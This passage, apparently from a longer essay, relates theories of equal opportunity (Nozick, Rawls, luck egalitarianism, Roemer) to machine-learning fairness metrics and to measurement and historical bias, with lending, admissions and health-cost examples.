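On the libertarian conception, which Robert Nozick most famously defended, people may do as they please with what they legitimately own, so long as they don't violate anyone's rights by force, fraud or theft. Any inequality that results from free choices within those limits is acceptable. A bank may therefore lend its own money by whatever rule it likes, and its model may use sex or race if that improves the predictions.

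Formal equality of opportunity, or "careers open to talents", requires an institution to consider all applicants and to judge them only on attributes relevant to the position. It permits any difference in qualifications, whatever the cause. If prejudice keeps women out of universities, an employer who demands a degree from every applicant still satisfies it. Heidari and colleagues equate this conception with blinding, which means removing the protected attribute from the model's inputs. The two seem to differ, because a blinded model can still violate formal equality of opportunity. For example, a lending model can infer sex from an applicant's browsing history and give women lower scores for it, though neither sex nor browsing history is a qualification for a loan.

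Substantive equality of opportunity also covers how people get their qualifications. Castro, O'Brien and Schwan, in *Fairness and Machine Fairness*, quote Arneson's definition, which requires that applicants are judged fairly and that everyone has "sufficient opportunity to develop the qualifications needed for successful application". The word "sufficient" makes this fairly undemanding. A country with decent state schools and superb private ones might meet it, even though the privately educated would win most of the best jobs. Rawls and the luck egalitarians both require more.

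### Rawls and the luck egalitarians

Rawls (1971), in *A Theory of Justice*, asks which principles people would choose for their society if they didn't know their class, their talents or their idea of a good life. He argues that they would choose equal basic liberties and allow economic inequalities only if these benefit everyone, and the least advantaged in particular. They would also choose fair equality of opportunity, which means that people with the same talent and the same willingness to use it should have the same prospects, whatever class they were born into. Rawls framed this principle in terms of social class, but Heidari and colleagues read it as covering sex and race too.

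Rawls accepts talent and ambition as causes of unequal positions, but not family background. Yet he does not think that anyone deserves their talent. He considers "the accidents of natural endowment" as morally arbitrary as social circumstances. Talent may decide who becomes a surgeon, but surgeons may be paid more only if the higher pay improves the position of the worst off.

Luck egalitarians judge inequalities by whether people are responsible for them. As Binns describes the view, inequalities are acceptable if they come from free choices and informed risks, but society should correct those that come from brute luck, such as being born with a debilitating illness. Having little marketable talent is also bad luck, so luck egalitarians object to the inequalities it causes, which fair equality of opportunity doesn't address.

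The philosophers who developed this approach disagreed about what counts as luck. In 1981, Ronald Dworkin argued for equalising people's resources, including their physical and mental powers, while leaving them responsible for their own preferences. G. A. Cohen objected in 1989 that people don't choose all their preferences either. He thought that someone who can enjoy only expensive things, through no choice of their own, may have a claim to compensation. Dworkin would generally reject that claim if the person identified with the taste.

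The theories diverge widely in the lending example, as in the case where the investigator traced the bank's whole ten-point gap to single parenthood.

| Theory | Causes of unequal outcomes it accepts | Response if the bank lends to fewer women as a result |
|---|---|---|
| Libertarian | Anything short of force, fraud, theft or other rights violations | No objection, even if the model uses sex |
| Formal | Differences in relevant qualifications, whatever their origin | No objection if the bank looks at finances and ignores sex |
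| Rawls's fair equality of opportunity | Talent and the willingness to use it | Objects if equally able and motivated men and women had unequal prospects, and looks first to social institutions |
| Luck egalitarian | Choices for which people are responsible | Objects to the extent that the women did not choose their situation |

### Roemer's ranks

Luck egalitarianism is hard to apply because people's circumstances affect how much effort they make. To address this, the economist John Roemer proposed sorting people into "types" with the same circumstances and measuring each person's effort by their rank within their type.

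Suppose pupils from quiet homes revise between 4 and 20 hours a week, and pupils from crowded homes between 2 and 10, with both groups spread evenly over their range. A pupil from a crowded home who revises for 8 hours revises more than 75% of her type. A pupil from a quiet home has to revise for 16 hours to exceed the same share of his type, and Roemer treats these two pupils as having made equal effort. A pupil from a quiet home who revises for 8 hours exceeds only 25% of his type, so Roemer counts him as having made much less effort than the pupil from a crowded home who revised for the same time.

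In a passage that Heidari and colleagues quote, Roemer justifies this by saying that the distribution of effort "is a characteristic of the type", not of any individual in it. No pupil chose to belong to a group whose members find it hard to revise. An equal-opportunity policy then gives the same prospects to people whose effort ranks equally within their own type, whatever that type is.

On the college's entrance test, a rural applicant who scored 72 and a city applicant who scored 82 each did better than 80% of their group. If the college treats place of origin as the circumstance and rank within the group as a sign of effort, Roemer's method implies cut-offs of 70 for rural applicants and 80 for city applicants. An officer who thinks the test is inaccurate would set the same cut-offs, but Roemer's argument holds even if the test measures everyone perfectly.

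The method has two weaknesses. It attributes every difference between types to circumstance, so if pupils from crowded homes revised less partly because they preferred to, it would compensate them for that preference too. It also attributes every difference within a type to effort, so the results depend on how finely someone divides the types. Suppose half the pupils from crowded homes look after younger siblings and revise for 2 to 6 hours, while the rest revise for 6 to 10. A pupil who revises for 6 hours is in the middle of the crowded-home type. Once carers form their own type, she is at the top of it if she is a carer and at the bottom of the remaining group if she isn't.

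### Heidari and colleagues' model

Heidari and colleagues turn the two substantive theories into conditions that a prediction model can meet or fail. They divide a person's features into z, for which it would be wrong to hold her accountable (such as sex and perhaps postcode), and w, for which it would be acceptable (such as job-related training). Each person has an "effort-based utility" d, meaning what she ought to get on the strength of w, and an actual utility a, meaning what she does get. The difference is her advantage:

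u = a − d.

A negative u means that she gets less than her due. The Rawlsian condition is that people who are due the same have the same chances of each level of advantage, whatever their circumstances:

P(U ≤ u | Z = z, D = d) = P(U ≤ u | Z = z′, D = d).

The luck egalitarian condition follows Roemer and replaces d with a person's rank π in her own group's distribution of d:

P(U ≤ u | Z = z, Π = π) = P(U ≤ u | Z = z′, Π = π).

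Using either condition requires deciding what people deserve. Suppose the bank decides that people who would repay on time deserve a loan and others don't. Then d is the recorded outcome, Y, and a is the bank's decision, Ŷ. A punctual payer whom the bank refuses has an advantage of −1, and a late payer whom it approves has an advantage of +1. The Rawlsian condition requires punctual men and women to have equal chances of −1, and late-paying men and women to have equal chances of +1, which is the same as separation.

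Other choices of d and a produce other well-known tests. The last column of the table applies each test to the bank's original model.

| Test | What people are due (d) | What people get (a) | Theory | Result for men and women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | The same for everyone | The decision | Rawlsian | Fails: 20% and 40% refused |
| Separation | The recorded outcome | The decision | Rawlsian | Fails: 10% and 23% of punctual payers refused |
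| Equal accuracy | The same for everyone | The squared error of the prediction | Rawlsian | Fails: 16% and 22% wrong |
| Sufficiency | The prediction | The recorded outcome | Luck egalitarian | Passes |

Writing the tests this way shows what each one assumes. Equal accuracy treats an undeserved loan and an undeserved refusal as equivalent. Separation assumes that everyone with the same label is equally deserving. Heidari and colleagues warn that this assumption can be wrong because past injustice may have affected the labels.

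Heidari and colleagues also use the table to reinterpret the impossibility results. Separation treats people's actual outcomes as the measure of what they are due, while sufficiency uses their predicted outcomes. Drink-driving law resembles sufficiency, since it punishes drivers for the risk they ran, whether or not they caused an accident. Heidari and colleagues argue that usually at most one of these assumptions is morally acceptable in a given setting, so often nothing is morally lost when a model cannot satisfy both tests. This argument is persuasive where one assumption clearly fits, but it does not help people who disagree about which one fits.

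The entry for sufficiency is the weakest in the table. With a = Y and d = Ŷ, a woman who would have repaid a loan but is refused one has an advantage of 1 − 0 = +1, so she counts as a winner under the model. Heidari and colleagues defend the assumption that a = Y with a case where it makes more sense, in which students use software that predicts whether they will pass an oral exam to decide when to take it. Passing benefits a student, but the prediction itself gives her nothing. With a loan, the decision itself is the benefit or the harm.

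The proof also doesn't really use Roemer's ranks. It treats a yes-or-no prediction as creating only two ranks, one for each prediction. But the bank approves 80% of men and 60% of women, so a man 30% of the way up his group's ranking is approved, while a woman 30% of the way up hers is refused. Roemer's method would compare these two people because they have the same rank. The proof instead compares approved men with approved women, and refused men with refused women, so the adjustment for group circumstances is lost. Sufficiency therefore follows only if one gives up the comparison by rank, which is what made the condition luck egalitarian.

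For predictions on a continuous scale, Heidari and colleagues propose maximising the average utility of the worst-off group while keeping the model's error below a limit. Using data about violent crime in 1,994 American communities, they compared this with an earlier method that narrows the gap between groups in over- and underprediction. The earlier method soon brought those gaps to zero but left the disadvantaged group with much lower average utility. Heidari and colleagues call such effects potentially "devastating". The experiment shows that equalising errors and helping the worst off can be different aims. But the utility functions were invented for the illustration, and the new method had an advantage because it was scored on the quantity it was designed to maximise.

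### Narrow, middle and broad views

*Relative notions of fairness*, another chapter of Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan's textbook, classifies views of equal opportunity by who has to act and when.

Under the narrow view, decision-makers should treat people similarly if they are similar now. A lender who follows it need not consider why an applicant's income is low. Nobody has to give anything up, because better criteria and data also help the lender.

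Under the broad view, society should give people of equal ability and ambition equal chances throughout their lives, for example by funding schools in poor districts as generously as schools in rich ones. The chapter attributes this view to Rawls. The view offers little guidance on any single decision, and taxpayers pay for the measures it requires.

The middle view asks decision-makers to discount differences that stem from past injustice or misfortune. A university might judge applicants' grades in light of the schools they attended and pay for summer classes to help some of them catch up, a cost it may never recover. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan admit that the middle view leaves open how far decision-makers should go. Taken to its conclusion, it could require a bank to approve a large loan for someone who cannot repay it, because she could have repaid it if not for past injustice or misfortune.

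The narrow view is close to formal equality of opportunity, and the broad view is Rawls's principle. Roemer's method resembles the middle view when a university or bank uses it to make decisions. Like Friedler and colleagues, the chapter adopts Roemer's idea that such disputes depend on when in life "the competition starts". A college may discount differences that arose in childhood, while an employer filling a senior post may reasonably judge candidates on what they have done in long careers.

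### Two Rawlsian metrics

The two schemes pair Rawls's view with different metrics. In Heidari and colleagues' main example, the metric is separation. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan link his view to demographic parity, though they call the relationship "tenuous", and they place equal error rates with the middle view. A bank that wanted to follow Rawls could approve 80 men and 75 women under separation, as in the earlier example, but would have to approve equal numbers under demographic parity.

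The conflict arises because the bank has no record of talent and ambition. If repayment stands in for them, Rawls's principle leads to separation. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan instead suppose that differences in ability and ambition cancel out between groups. Write t for a person's combined talent and ambition. A group's approval rate is then

P(Ŷ = 1 | z) = Σ P(Ŷ = 1 | t, z) × P(t | z), summed over all levels of t.

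If equally talented and ambitious people have equal chances of approval, and both groups have the same mix of talent and ambition, the groups must have equal approval rates. Heidari and colleagues also derive demographic parity from Rawls, but only by assuming that every individual is due the same. The assumption that the groups have the same mix is much weaker and easier to believe.

If talent and ambition are distributed equally between the sexes, a bank that follows Rawls's principle will approve men and women at equal rates, but equal rates don't prove that it has followed it. Suppose half of each sex is highly talented and ambitious. A bank might approve 90% of those men, 50% of the other men, and 70% of women in either group. It would approve 70% of each sex and satisfy demographic parity, yet a highly talented and ambitious woman would have a worse chance of approval than a man like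 her.

In Heidari and colleagues' Rawlsian condition, circumstances must not affect what a person is due. Under separation, what a borrower is due depends on repayment. If single parenthood counts as a circumstance and makes people pay late, then circumstances do affect what borrowers are due, and separation is not Rawlsian by Heidari and colleagues' own definition.

Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan defend equal error rates on different grounds. They argue that wrongly refusing a loan to someone who would repay on time burdens her and perhaps her family, and that a group bearing more of this burden may fall further behind. They also concede that equal error rates are the hardest of the main criteria to connect to a moral principle. If one group holds less secure jobs, and nobody can foresee the layoffs that lead to defaults, better data will not equalise the error rates. In *What Is the Point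 of Equality in Machine Learning Fairness?*, Kong (2025) pairs the narrow view with calibration, whereas the textbook's table pairs it with individual fairness.

These disagreements make "Rawlsian" a poor label for a metric. Anyone who uses it needs to say what stands in for talent and ambition, and whether the groups are alike in them. The second answer depends on a worldview, which Rawls's principle does not supply.

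### Where effort ends

Every substantive theory of equal opportunity has to distinguish what people are responsible for from what merely happens to them. Heidari and colleagues assume that someone else has made this distinction, and they cite Roemer's suggestion that societies should make it democratically. How it is made can matter more than which fairness metric is used.

Suppose the bank's file shows that 10 of the 100 men and 40 of the 100 women are single parents. Half the single parents of each sex repay on time (5 men and 20 women), as do five-sixths of everyone else (75 men and 50 women). In total, 80 men and 70 women again repay on time, and men and women in the same kind of household repay equally often. The bank can make 150 loans and has no other useful information.

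If people are accountable for single parenthood, the bank can refuse all single parents and lend to everyone else. It then approves 90 men and 60 women, and 125 of the 150 borrowers (83%) repay on time. If single parenthood is a circumstance, the bank should give single parents the same chance of a loan as everyone else. Lending to a random three-quarters of each group would give, on average, 75 loans to men and 75 to women, and 75% of borrowers would repay on time. Reclassifying single parenthood from w to z therefore shifts an average of 15 loans from men to women, without the bank considering anyone's sex.

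The bank can't tell from the file which treatment is right. One woman may be a widow, another may have left a violent husband, and a third may have decided to have a child alone. Binns points out that data usually lack the facts needed to judge responsibility, such as people's life experience and relationships. He also says a luck egalitarian could object that COMPAS used facts which defendants may not have chosen, such as coming from a family or neighbourhood with more crime.

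Binns reports Elizabeth Anderson's objection that luck egalitarianism abandons people who give up paid work to care for dependants, because they chose to do so. Some luck egalitarians reply that people who take on a disadvantage for the sake of others may deserve compensation even though they chose it. On that view, the bank would need to know who benefited from a choice as well as who made it.

Rawls denies that even superior effort makes a person deserve special rewards, because the willingness to try depends partly on a fortunate upbringing, as Justice Harvard's *What's A Fair Start?* explains. If he is right, there may be no measure of effort unaffected by circumstance, which the condition that Heidari and colleagues name after him requires. Roemer avoids this problem in comparisons between types by ranking people's effort within their own type. But within a type, a pupil still gets credit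 for having parents who taught her to persevere, unless that upbringing is also counted as a circumstance.

### One lender and the basic structure

Rawls's principles also may not apply to a lender's model at all. Rawls describes his subject as the "basic structure" of society, the way its major institutions distribute rights, duties and the benefits of cooperation. His examples of these institutions include the constitution, competitive markets, private property and the family. His theory does not cover individual decisions, though he acknowledges that people call those just or unjust too.

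Silva (2025), in *Justice and AI Fairness*, thinks the jump from principles for a constitution to constraints on an algorithm's outputs is too big. Rawls also wrote about how an unjust society should become just, but Silva thinks even that part of the theory might permit leaving a particular bias alone if that helped society move towards the ideal. Silva adds that researchers misapply Rawls's rule about benefiting the worst off when they use it for groups defined by race or sex, because by that Rawls meant people with the least income and wealth. *Developing a Philosophical Framework for Fair Machine Learning* (2022) draws on Fazelpour and Lipton to raise a related worry, that philosophers developed such principles as ideal theory, at some distance from any application.

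Others think the basic structure now includes some algorithms. *Fairness and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that AI applications "co-mediate" it, since hiring and welfare systems affect which opportunities people have. Iason Gabriel, whom Silva cites, accepts that nobody can assume AI belongs to the basic structure, but argues for including it.

Whether Rawls's principles apply to a credit scoring system seems to depend on its scale. If one bank refuses a woman and ten others assess her by different methods, the refusal changes her prospects very little. If all eleven buy the same score, it largely determines whether she can get credit, and it starts to resemble the market institutions Rawls lists. His principles would then apply to the credit system as a whole. They would give legislators a reason to regulate scoring or pay for childcare, but a single bank couldn't use them to decide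 which error rates to equalise.

This also affects who should pay. In the household example, ignoring single parenthood adds 12 or 13 late payers to the 150 borrowers. On the middle view, the bank bears that cost, though it may pass it on to its customers. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan say that on the broad view, the government should use tax money to subsidise whatever it needs private institutions to do. A small lender could therefore accept Rawls's theory of justice and still deny that it should bear these losses alone.

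### Two reasons to use a protected attribute

Formal equality of opportunity requires the bank to leave sex out of its model. In *Investigating Bias with a Synthetic Data Generator*, Castelnovo, Crupi and colleagues (2022) observe that the libertarian and substantive views can both permit some use of protected attributes. They say the libertarian view does so because such attributes are "a property of the self", and the substantive view because decision-makers should know how these attributes influence the rest of the data.

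The observation is right, but the reason attributed to libertarians is doubtful. Castelnovo and colleagues describe the libertarian view as holding people accountable for all their features, including sex. In Heidari and colleagues' account, the bank may refuse a loan because it owns the money. A libertarian can therefore say that the bank owes a woman no loan without holding her responsible for her sex.

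A libertarian bank may choose whether to consider an applicant's sex, but a bank that tries to correct for unequal circumstances may have to consider it, because it cannot estimate how an applicant would have fared with better opportunities without knowing what held her back. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan make this point about the middle view and note that it conflicts with the narrow view.

The two uses can lead to opposite decisions. Suppose the bank has no record of who is a single parent. Sex then helps to predict repayment, and a libertarian bank that wanted accurate scores would give women lower ones, because 70% of women repay compared with 80% of men. A luck egalitarian bank that regarded this gap as undeserved would use sex to raise women's scores. If the bank did record household type, sex would add nothing to the predictions in this example, because men and women in the same kind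 of household repay equally often. The luck egalitarian bank could then also stop using sex and adjust for single parenthood directly, which would help the 10 single fathers as well.

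## Measurement bias and why most theories of justice condemn it

Measurement bias arises when the errors in a record depend on which group a person belongs to. For example, the lenient clerks recorded ten late-paying men as having paid on time. Most theories of equal opportunity condemn this, though they disagree about whether a bank should make allowances for single parents.

### Bias and noise

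Every record contains errors, and many of them do little harm to comparisons between groups. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, use height to explain why. If h is a person's true height, a single measurement is

ĥ = h + ε,

where ε is the error. With a good ruler the errors average zero, so the mean of many measurements approaches h. Heights on dating websites are different. Jacobs and Wallach cite research which found that men and women both overstate their height there, but that men do so more often and by more. Averaging thousands of profiles would not remove this error, and the difference between the sexes would look larger than it is.

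The bank's file contains yes-or-no entries. Write Y′ for whether a borrower really paid on time and Y for what the clerks wrote. The file is free of measurement bias if

P(Y = 1 | Y′ = y, A = man) = P(Y = 1 | Y′ = y, A = woman), for y = 0 and y = 1.

This is the separation condition applied to the record instead of the decision. The lenient clerks violate it because they overlooked ten of the thirty men who paid late. A man who paid late therefore had a one-in-three chance of a clean record, while a woman who paid late had no chance of one.

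Now suppose the clerks were merely careless and wrote down the wrong outcome for a random tenth of borrowers. If 70 of 100 men and 70 of 100 women really paid on time, the file would list 66 of each as punctual (63 correctly and 3 by mistake). Some punctual people would have an undeserved bad record, but the file would show no gap between the sexes. If the true figures were 80 men and 70 women, the file would show 74 and 66. On average, random error of this kind hides part of a real gap and does not create one.

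Castelnovo and colleagues define measurement bias more loosely, as the use of a proxy that depends on a protected attribute. This definition is too broad because it can include accurate measurements. For example, heights measured with a perfect ruler depend on sex because men are taller on average. The dependence is an error only if it remains among people of the same true height.

### Biased features and biased labels

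The college's entrance test would be a biased feature if it understated rural applicants' ability by 10 points. Suppose the college trains a model to predict who will graduate, and its graduation records are correct. Rural students who scored 72 graduate as often as city students who scored 82. A model trained with data on where applicants come from will learn this pattern and correct for the test's bias, so correct labels can make up for a biased feature. But if the model is blinded to where applicants come from and can't tell the groups apart, it gives the same prediction to everyone who scored 72, which is too low for the rural applicants and too high for the city ones.

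A biased label is harder to deal with, because the model has nothing sounder to learn from. Yeom and Tschantz point out that a sentencing judge presumably wants to know whether the defendant will commit another crime, but the records show only who was caught. They cite evidence that Black Americans are arrested more often than white Americans for the same crime. Suppose that 40 of 100 people in each of two groups reoffend, and that police arrest three-quarters of the reoffenders in the first group and half in the second. The records will show 30 reoffenders in the first group and 20 in the second. A model trained on them will rate the first group as riskier, and a test on new records from the same source will seem to confirm this, because those records contain the same error.

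COMPAS counts new arrests as reoffending and uses criminal history as an input. If both reflect heavier policing of the same people, criminal history will look like a useful predictor and its bias will be harder to detect. Jacobs and Wallach add that COMPAS would probably agree with other risk scores that count arrests, which could give its users a false sense of security.

Nobody has a complete list of offences, so the size of the error in arrest data is uncertain. Measurement bias is easier to study in hospital records, which can contain both the proxy and a much closer measure of the trait that matters.

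### Health costs as a proxy for health need

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines a commercial algorithm that US health systems use to choose patients for "high-risk care management" programmes. These programmes give people with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. By industry estimates, health systems apply such tools to roughly 200 million people a year.

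The researchers obtained the algorithm's inputs and scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015, and linked them to later costs and medical records. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if their risk was above the 97th percentile. It referred those above the 55th to their own doctors, who considered whether to enrol them.

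Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8, a difference of 26.3%. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than White patients with the same scores.

The algorithm did not use race as an input. The problem came from its label, the patient's total medical spending in the following year. The score predicted spending accurately for both groups. At the median score, Black patients cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. But among people with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients, so the score was badly calibrated for health. All the patients had insurance, so Obermeyer and colleagues suggest other reasons for the lower spending, including transport,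 work and childcare, lower trust in the health system, and doctors' prejudices.

To estimate the effect on enrolment, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of automatically identified patients who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. This is probably more than any real algorithm could achieve, because the simulation used patients' actual health in the year the algorithm was meant to predict.

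In a second experiment, the researchers trained three new models in the same way but with different labels. In the highest-risk group, 14.1% of patients were Black when the label was total cost, and 26.7% were Black when it was the number of active chronic conditions. The share was between these two when the label was avoidable costs from emergency visits and hospital stays. The models differed much less in how well they predicted. At most, the gap was between 16.5% of all spending for the patients the cost model ranked highest and 12.1% for those the chronic-conditions model ranked highest.

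Doctors did not make up for the faulty label. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with the 18.3% expected from picking at random among patients with similar scores. Obermeyer and colleagues say that doctors corrected a small part of the bias, but a difference this small could easily be due to chance (P = 0.83).

According to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*, the manufacturer confirmed the finding on a national data set of more than 3.5 million patients. It then worked with the researchers on a label combining predicted costs with predicted chronic conditions, which reduced the bias by more than 80% on one measure.

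In this case, measurement bias made the differences between groups look smaller than they were, whereas Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2021), in *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity*, say that it makes them look bigger. A definition limited to that effect would exclude this case. Black patients had 58% more active chronic conditions than White patients (1.90 against 1.20) but cost only 12% more ($8,442 against $7,540). Comparing enrolment with population was also misleading. Black patients made up 11.9% of the sample and 17.7% of those automatically identified, so demographic parity would have reduced their share. The figure of about 18%, which Jacobs and Wallach treat as a warning sign, looks low only to someone who already knows how ill the patients were.

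### Later work on biased labels

Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, returned to this case using a synthetic version of the data that Obermeyer and colleagues had released. They kept the cost label and changed the inputs. One model used all 150 available variables, while a simpler one used 128, leaving out demographic variables and past costs. They counted how many of the patients each model selected would have at least three chronic diseases the following year. At every programme size, the simpler model selected more of these patients and more Black patients.

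A model can, surprisingly, improve when it has less information. Suppose two people have two past arrests each, but one lives where police catch half of all offenders and the other where they catch a quarter. We would estimate that the first person committed about four offences and the second about eight. If the neighbourhood itself has little influence on crime, the first person is less likely to offend again, but heavier policing may still make them more likely to be arrested again. Adding the neighbourhood to the model would then make it better at predicting arrests but worse at predicting crime.

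Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove a general version of this. In simple linear models, leaving out a variable improves predictions of the true outcome if, given the other inputs, the variable is positively related to the label and negatively related to the true outcome, or the reverse. If the label contains only independent random noise, extra information generally helps. Whether an error is biased or random therefore affects how to build a model as well as how to judge the error. The researchers had real arrest records for 25,918 felony cases but had to simulate the offences, so their results on crime depend on what they assumed about neighbourhoods and crime.

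Another group tested a method called AEquity on the health-cost data. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care Datasets* reports that 1,024 patient records, 3% of those available, were enough to detect the biased label and help choose a fairer one. The method compared total costs with alternative labels, avoidable costs and chronic conditions, which somebody still had to propose.

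### Responsibility and merit

Hertweck and colleagues offer two arguments that decisions based on biased measurements are unjust as well as inefficient. The first appeals to responsibility. A woman has no control over whether clerks are stricter with women, so she is not responsible for the worse record that results, and it is unfair to make people bear burdens they are not responsible for. The second appeals to merit. If a man and a woman contribute equally to society, but he receives a benefit she is denied because a biased measure makes him appear to contribute more, he is treated better without deserving it.

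Luck egalitarians can accept the responsibility argument as it stands. Meritocrats, who think benefits should go to those who have earned them, can accept the merit argument. People who believe only in formal equality of opportunity can accept the merit argument too, because a biased measure leads the bank to judge applicants partly on something other than their qualifications.

Rawls can't use the merit argument, because he denies that talent or effort makes people deserving. But he can object that a test that understates one group's ability violates fair equality of opportunity, because it gives equally talented and motivated people unequal prospects. Libertarians are the exception. They would let a bank lend as it likes, although the bank has a commercial reason to find the good customers it is turning away.

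People can condemn the clerks' entries from very different premises, so finding measurement bias does little to show which theory of justice is right. A bank can correct the entries without accepting luck egalitarianism or having any view about single parents.

Luck egalitarians and meritocrats also have reason to object to random error, because neither of their arguments depends on groups. An applicant who had a fever on the day of the entrance test is not responsible for her low score, and she may be as able as people who were admitted. Random error is less objectionable under fair equality of opportunity, because it gives equally able city and rural applicants the same prospects before they sit the test. Supporters of all three theories still have good reason to worry more about group-dependent error. Random mistakes tend to even out over many decisions, but a woman whom clerks treat strictly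 at one bank may be treated the same way at the next.

The merit argument also needs adapting for health care, because places in a care programme are given for need rather than merit. The objection there must be that people with equal needs received unequal help.

### Choosing what to measure

Both arguments depend on people knowing what a measurement is supposed to capture. Jacobs and Wallach, like Friedler and colleagues, call this the construct. Construct validity is the degree to which the data capture the construct, while reliability is whether repeated measurements agree when the construct has not changed. Jacobs and Wallach divide construct validity into seven aspects.

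| Aspect of validity | Question | Example from Jacobs and Wallach |
|---|---|---|
| Face | Do the results look plausible? | An experienced teacher scored 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next |
| Content | Does the measure cover the whole construct and nothing else? | Arrest records include false arrests and omit crimes without an arrest |
| Convergent | Does it agree with other measures already known to be sound? | A teacher got a low score despite excellent reviews from her principal, colleagues and pupils' parents |
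| Discriminant | Does it pick up something other than the construct? | Health costs reflect access to care, which differs by race |
| Predictive | Does it predict related facts that the measure leaves out? | Black and white patients with similar future costs were not equally healthy |
| Hypothesis | Does it support what researchers believe about the construct? | Income links low status to poor health, but not for students with wealthy families |
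| Consequential | What happens when people use it? | Schools that rely on test-based teacher scores encourage "teaching to the test" |

*Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* disputes how much such checks can achieve. It argues that health costs would have passed a conventional test of construct validity, because they reliably measure how much care people use, and that the real fault was ethical. As the table shows, costs would have failed Jacobs and Wallach's tests as a measure of need. The two positions are compatible, because costs can be a valid measure of use without being a valid measure of need. But a hospital can't use the tests to decide which of the two it ought to care about.

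Obermeyer and colleagues accept that cost was in one respect a reasonable label for the algorithm to predict, since the programmes aim partly to save money. But they argue that the programmes work mainly by preventing medical crises, and that they increase some other kinds of spending. An insurer that wanted only to find its most expensive patients could accept every number in the study and still deny that the score was biased. A critic would have to reply with a claim about justice, namely that scarce nursing care should go to the people who need it most.

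Creditworthiness raises the same problem. Using a lending example from Binns, Hertweck and colleagues classify the clerks' leniency as measurement bias and the single parents' difficulties as life's bias, meaning the influence of people's circumstances on the abilities they develop. This classification assumes that creditworthiness is the ability to repay on time. If so, hardship is part of what the bank wants to know about, and a late payment by a mother whose childcare costs have jumped is accurate evidence of her creditworthiness.

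But creditworthiness could instead be defined as conscientiousness, meaning that a person pays whenever they have the money. The same late payment would then be misleading. In the earlier household example, half of the 10 single fathers and half of the 40 single mothers paid on time, compared with five-sixths of everyone else. Suppose that five-sixths of single parents are conscientious too, and that hardship explains their extra late payments. The file then lists about 13 conscientious women and 3 conscientious men as late payers, and the correct figure for each sex is about 83. The whole ten-point gap is measurement bias, even though every payment date in the file is accurate.

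For a loan, the ability to repay seems the better thing to measure. The bank needs its money back, and a loan that a single parent can't afford may leave her worse off. The bank might still have to decide whether it cares about repayment on time or eventual repayment, since a borrower who is often late but always pays could be a good customer. An employer using the same file to judge an applicant's dependability would have much less reason to count hardship against her.

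The freedom to choose a definition of ability can be abused. A college that defines ability as whatever its test measures will never find the test biased, and a critic who defines it as whatever would make the groups equal will find bias in every gap between them. Requiring the college to name the construct before it looks at the scores, and to explain why it suits the decision, can limit both abuses.

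Consequential validity depends more directly on values. Jacobs and Wallach say that people should not use a measure where its consequences would compromise values they wish to uphold. That may be good advice, but anyone who calls a measure invalid for this reason has already applied a view about justice, so they can't then present the invalidity as neutral evidence for that view.

### Accurate records of the wrong thing

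The choice of construct also helps resolve a disagreement about WYSIWYG, the worldview that data record the relevant traits accurately. Castelnovo and colleagues say that measurement bias can occur even under WYSIWYG, because choosing a data set determines what can be observed. In *Bias on Demand*, Baumann, Castelnovo and colleagues (2023) say that WYSIWYG assumes there is no measurement bias. The two papers share four authors and much of their wording, so the later statement looks more like a correction than a reply.

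The later statement is right about the worldview as Friedler and colleagues defined it. If a record understates one group's trait by more than the tiny error they allow, WYSIWYG is false for that record, whether a clerk entered the wrong figure or a manager chose the wrong data set.

The situation Castelnovo and colleagues describe does nevertheless occur. An administrator might rightly trust the hospital's billing records completely while recognising that they are the wrong records for finding the sickest patients. WYSIWYG then holds if the construct is spending, but not if it is need. She can therefore trust the bills and still replace the label. But if she admits that costs understate the needs of Black patients, she can't consistently accept WYSIWYG about costs as a measure of need.

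## Historical bias and the claim that groups start out equal

Historical bias is a real, accurately recorded difference between groups that came from unjust social conditions. Even perfect measurement and sampling would reproduce it, so the groups may still differ after a bank corrects its clerks' entries or a hospital replaces health costs with a better measure of illness.

In Suresh and Guttag's example, even a flawless count of crimes might reflect historical factors that led to more crime in poorer neighbourhoods. In *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*, Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2018) consider a similar case and conclude that the data would be free of bias in the statistical sense but not the normative one. One of their reasons is that social injustice can affect which acts the law defines as crimes, and more careful counting would not change that.

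Establishing historical bias also requires different evidence. An auditor could confirm every payment date in the bank's file against its account statements and still not know why fewer women than men paid on time. Explaining that requires research into how the women came to be in their situation.

Baumann and colleagues say that historical bias occurs when a relevant variable depends on a protected attribute but "in principle it should not". In their simulations they write

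R = −βA + N,

where R is a resource such as salary, A is 1 for the disadvantaged group and 0 for everyone else, and N is variation with the same distribution in both groups. The size of the historical bias is β.

An example from Castelnovo and colleagues fits this definition less well. They suggest that a lending model has historical bias if it learns from loan officers' past decisions instead of actual repayments. But those decisions are a stand-in for repayment, and a better label would remove the officers' prejudice from the data. Suresh and Guttag treat human decisions used this way as a source of measurement bias, which seems right.

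### Potential and realised ability

Friedler and colleagues apply one axiom, "we're all equal", both to groups that are equal now and to groups that would have been equal in better circumstances. Hertweck and colleagues object that this merges what people can do with what they could have become. They add a potential space for people's innate potential before the construct space, which they reserve for realised abilities.

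Hertweck and colleagues give the example of a company hiring salespeople. A candidate's potential might include innate intelligence or a disposition to be outgoing. Her realised ability is how well she can sell when the company is hiring, after her family, school, university and internships have shaped it. Her CV and interview are measurements of that ability. Life's bias is whatever happens between potential and ability. They date potential to conception, so even a mother's living conditions during pregnancy can be a source of life's bias.

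There are now two ways for groups to be equal, and neither implies the other.

| Equal potential | Equal realised abilities | Example |
|---|---|---|
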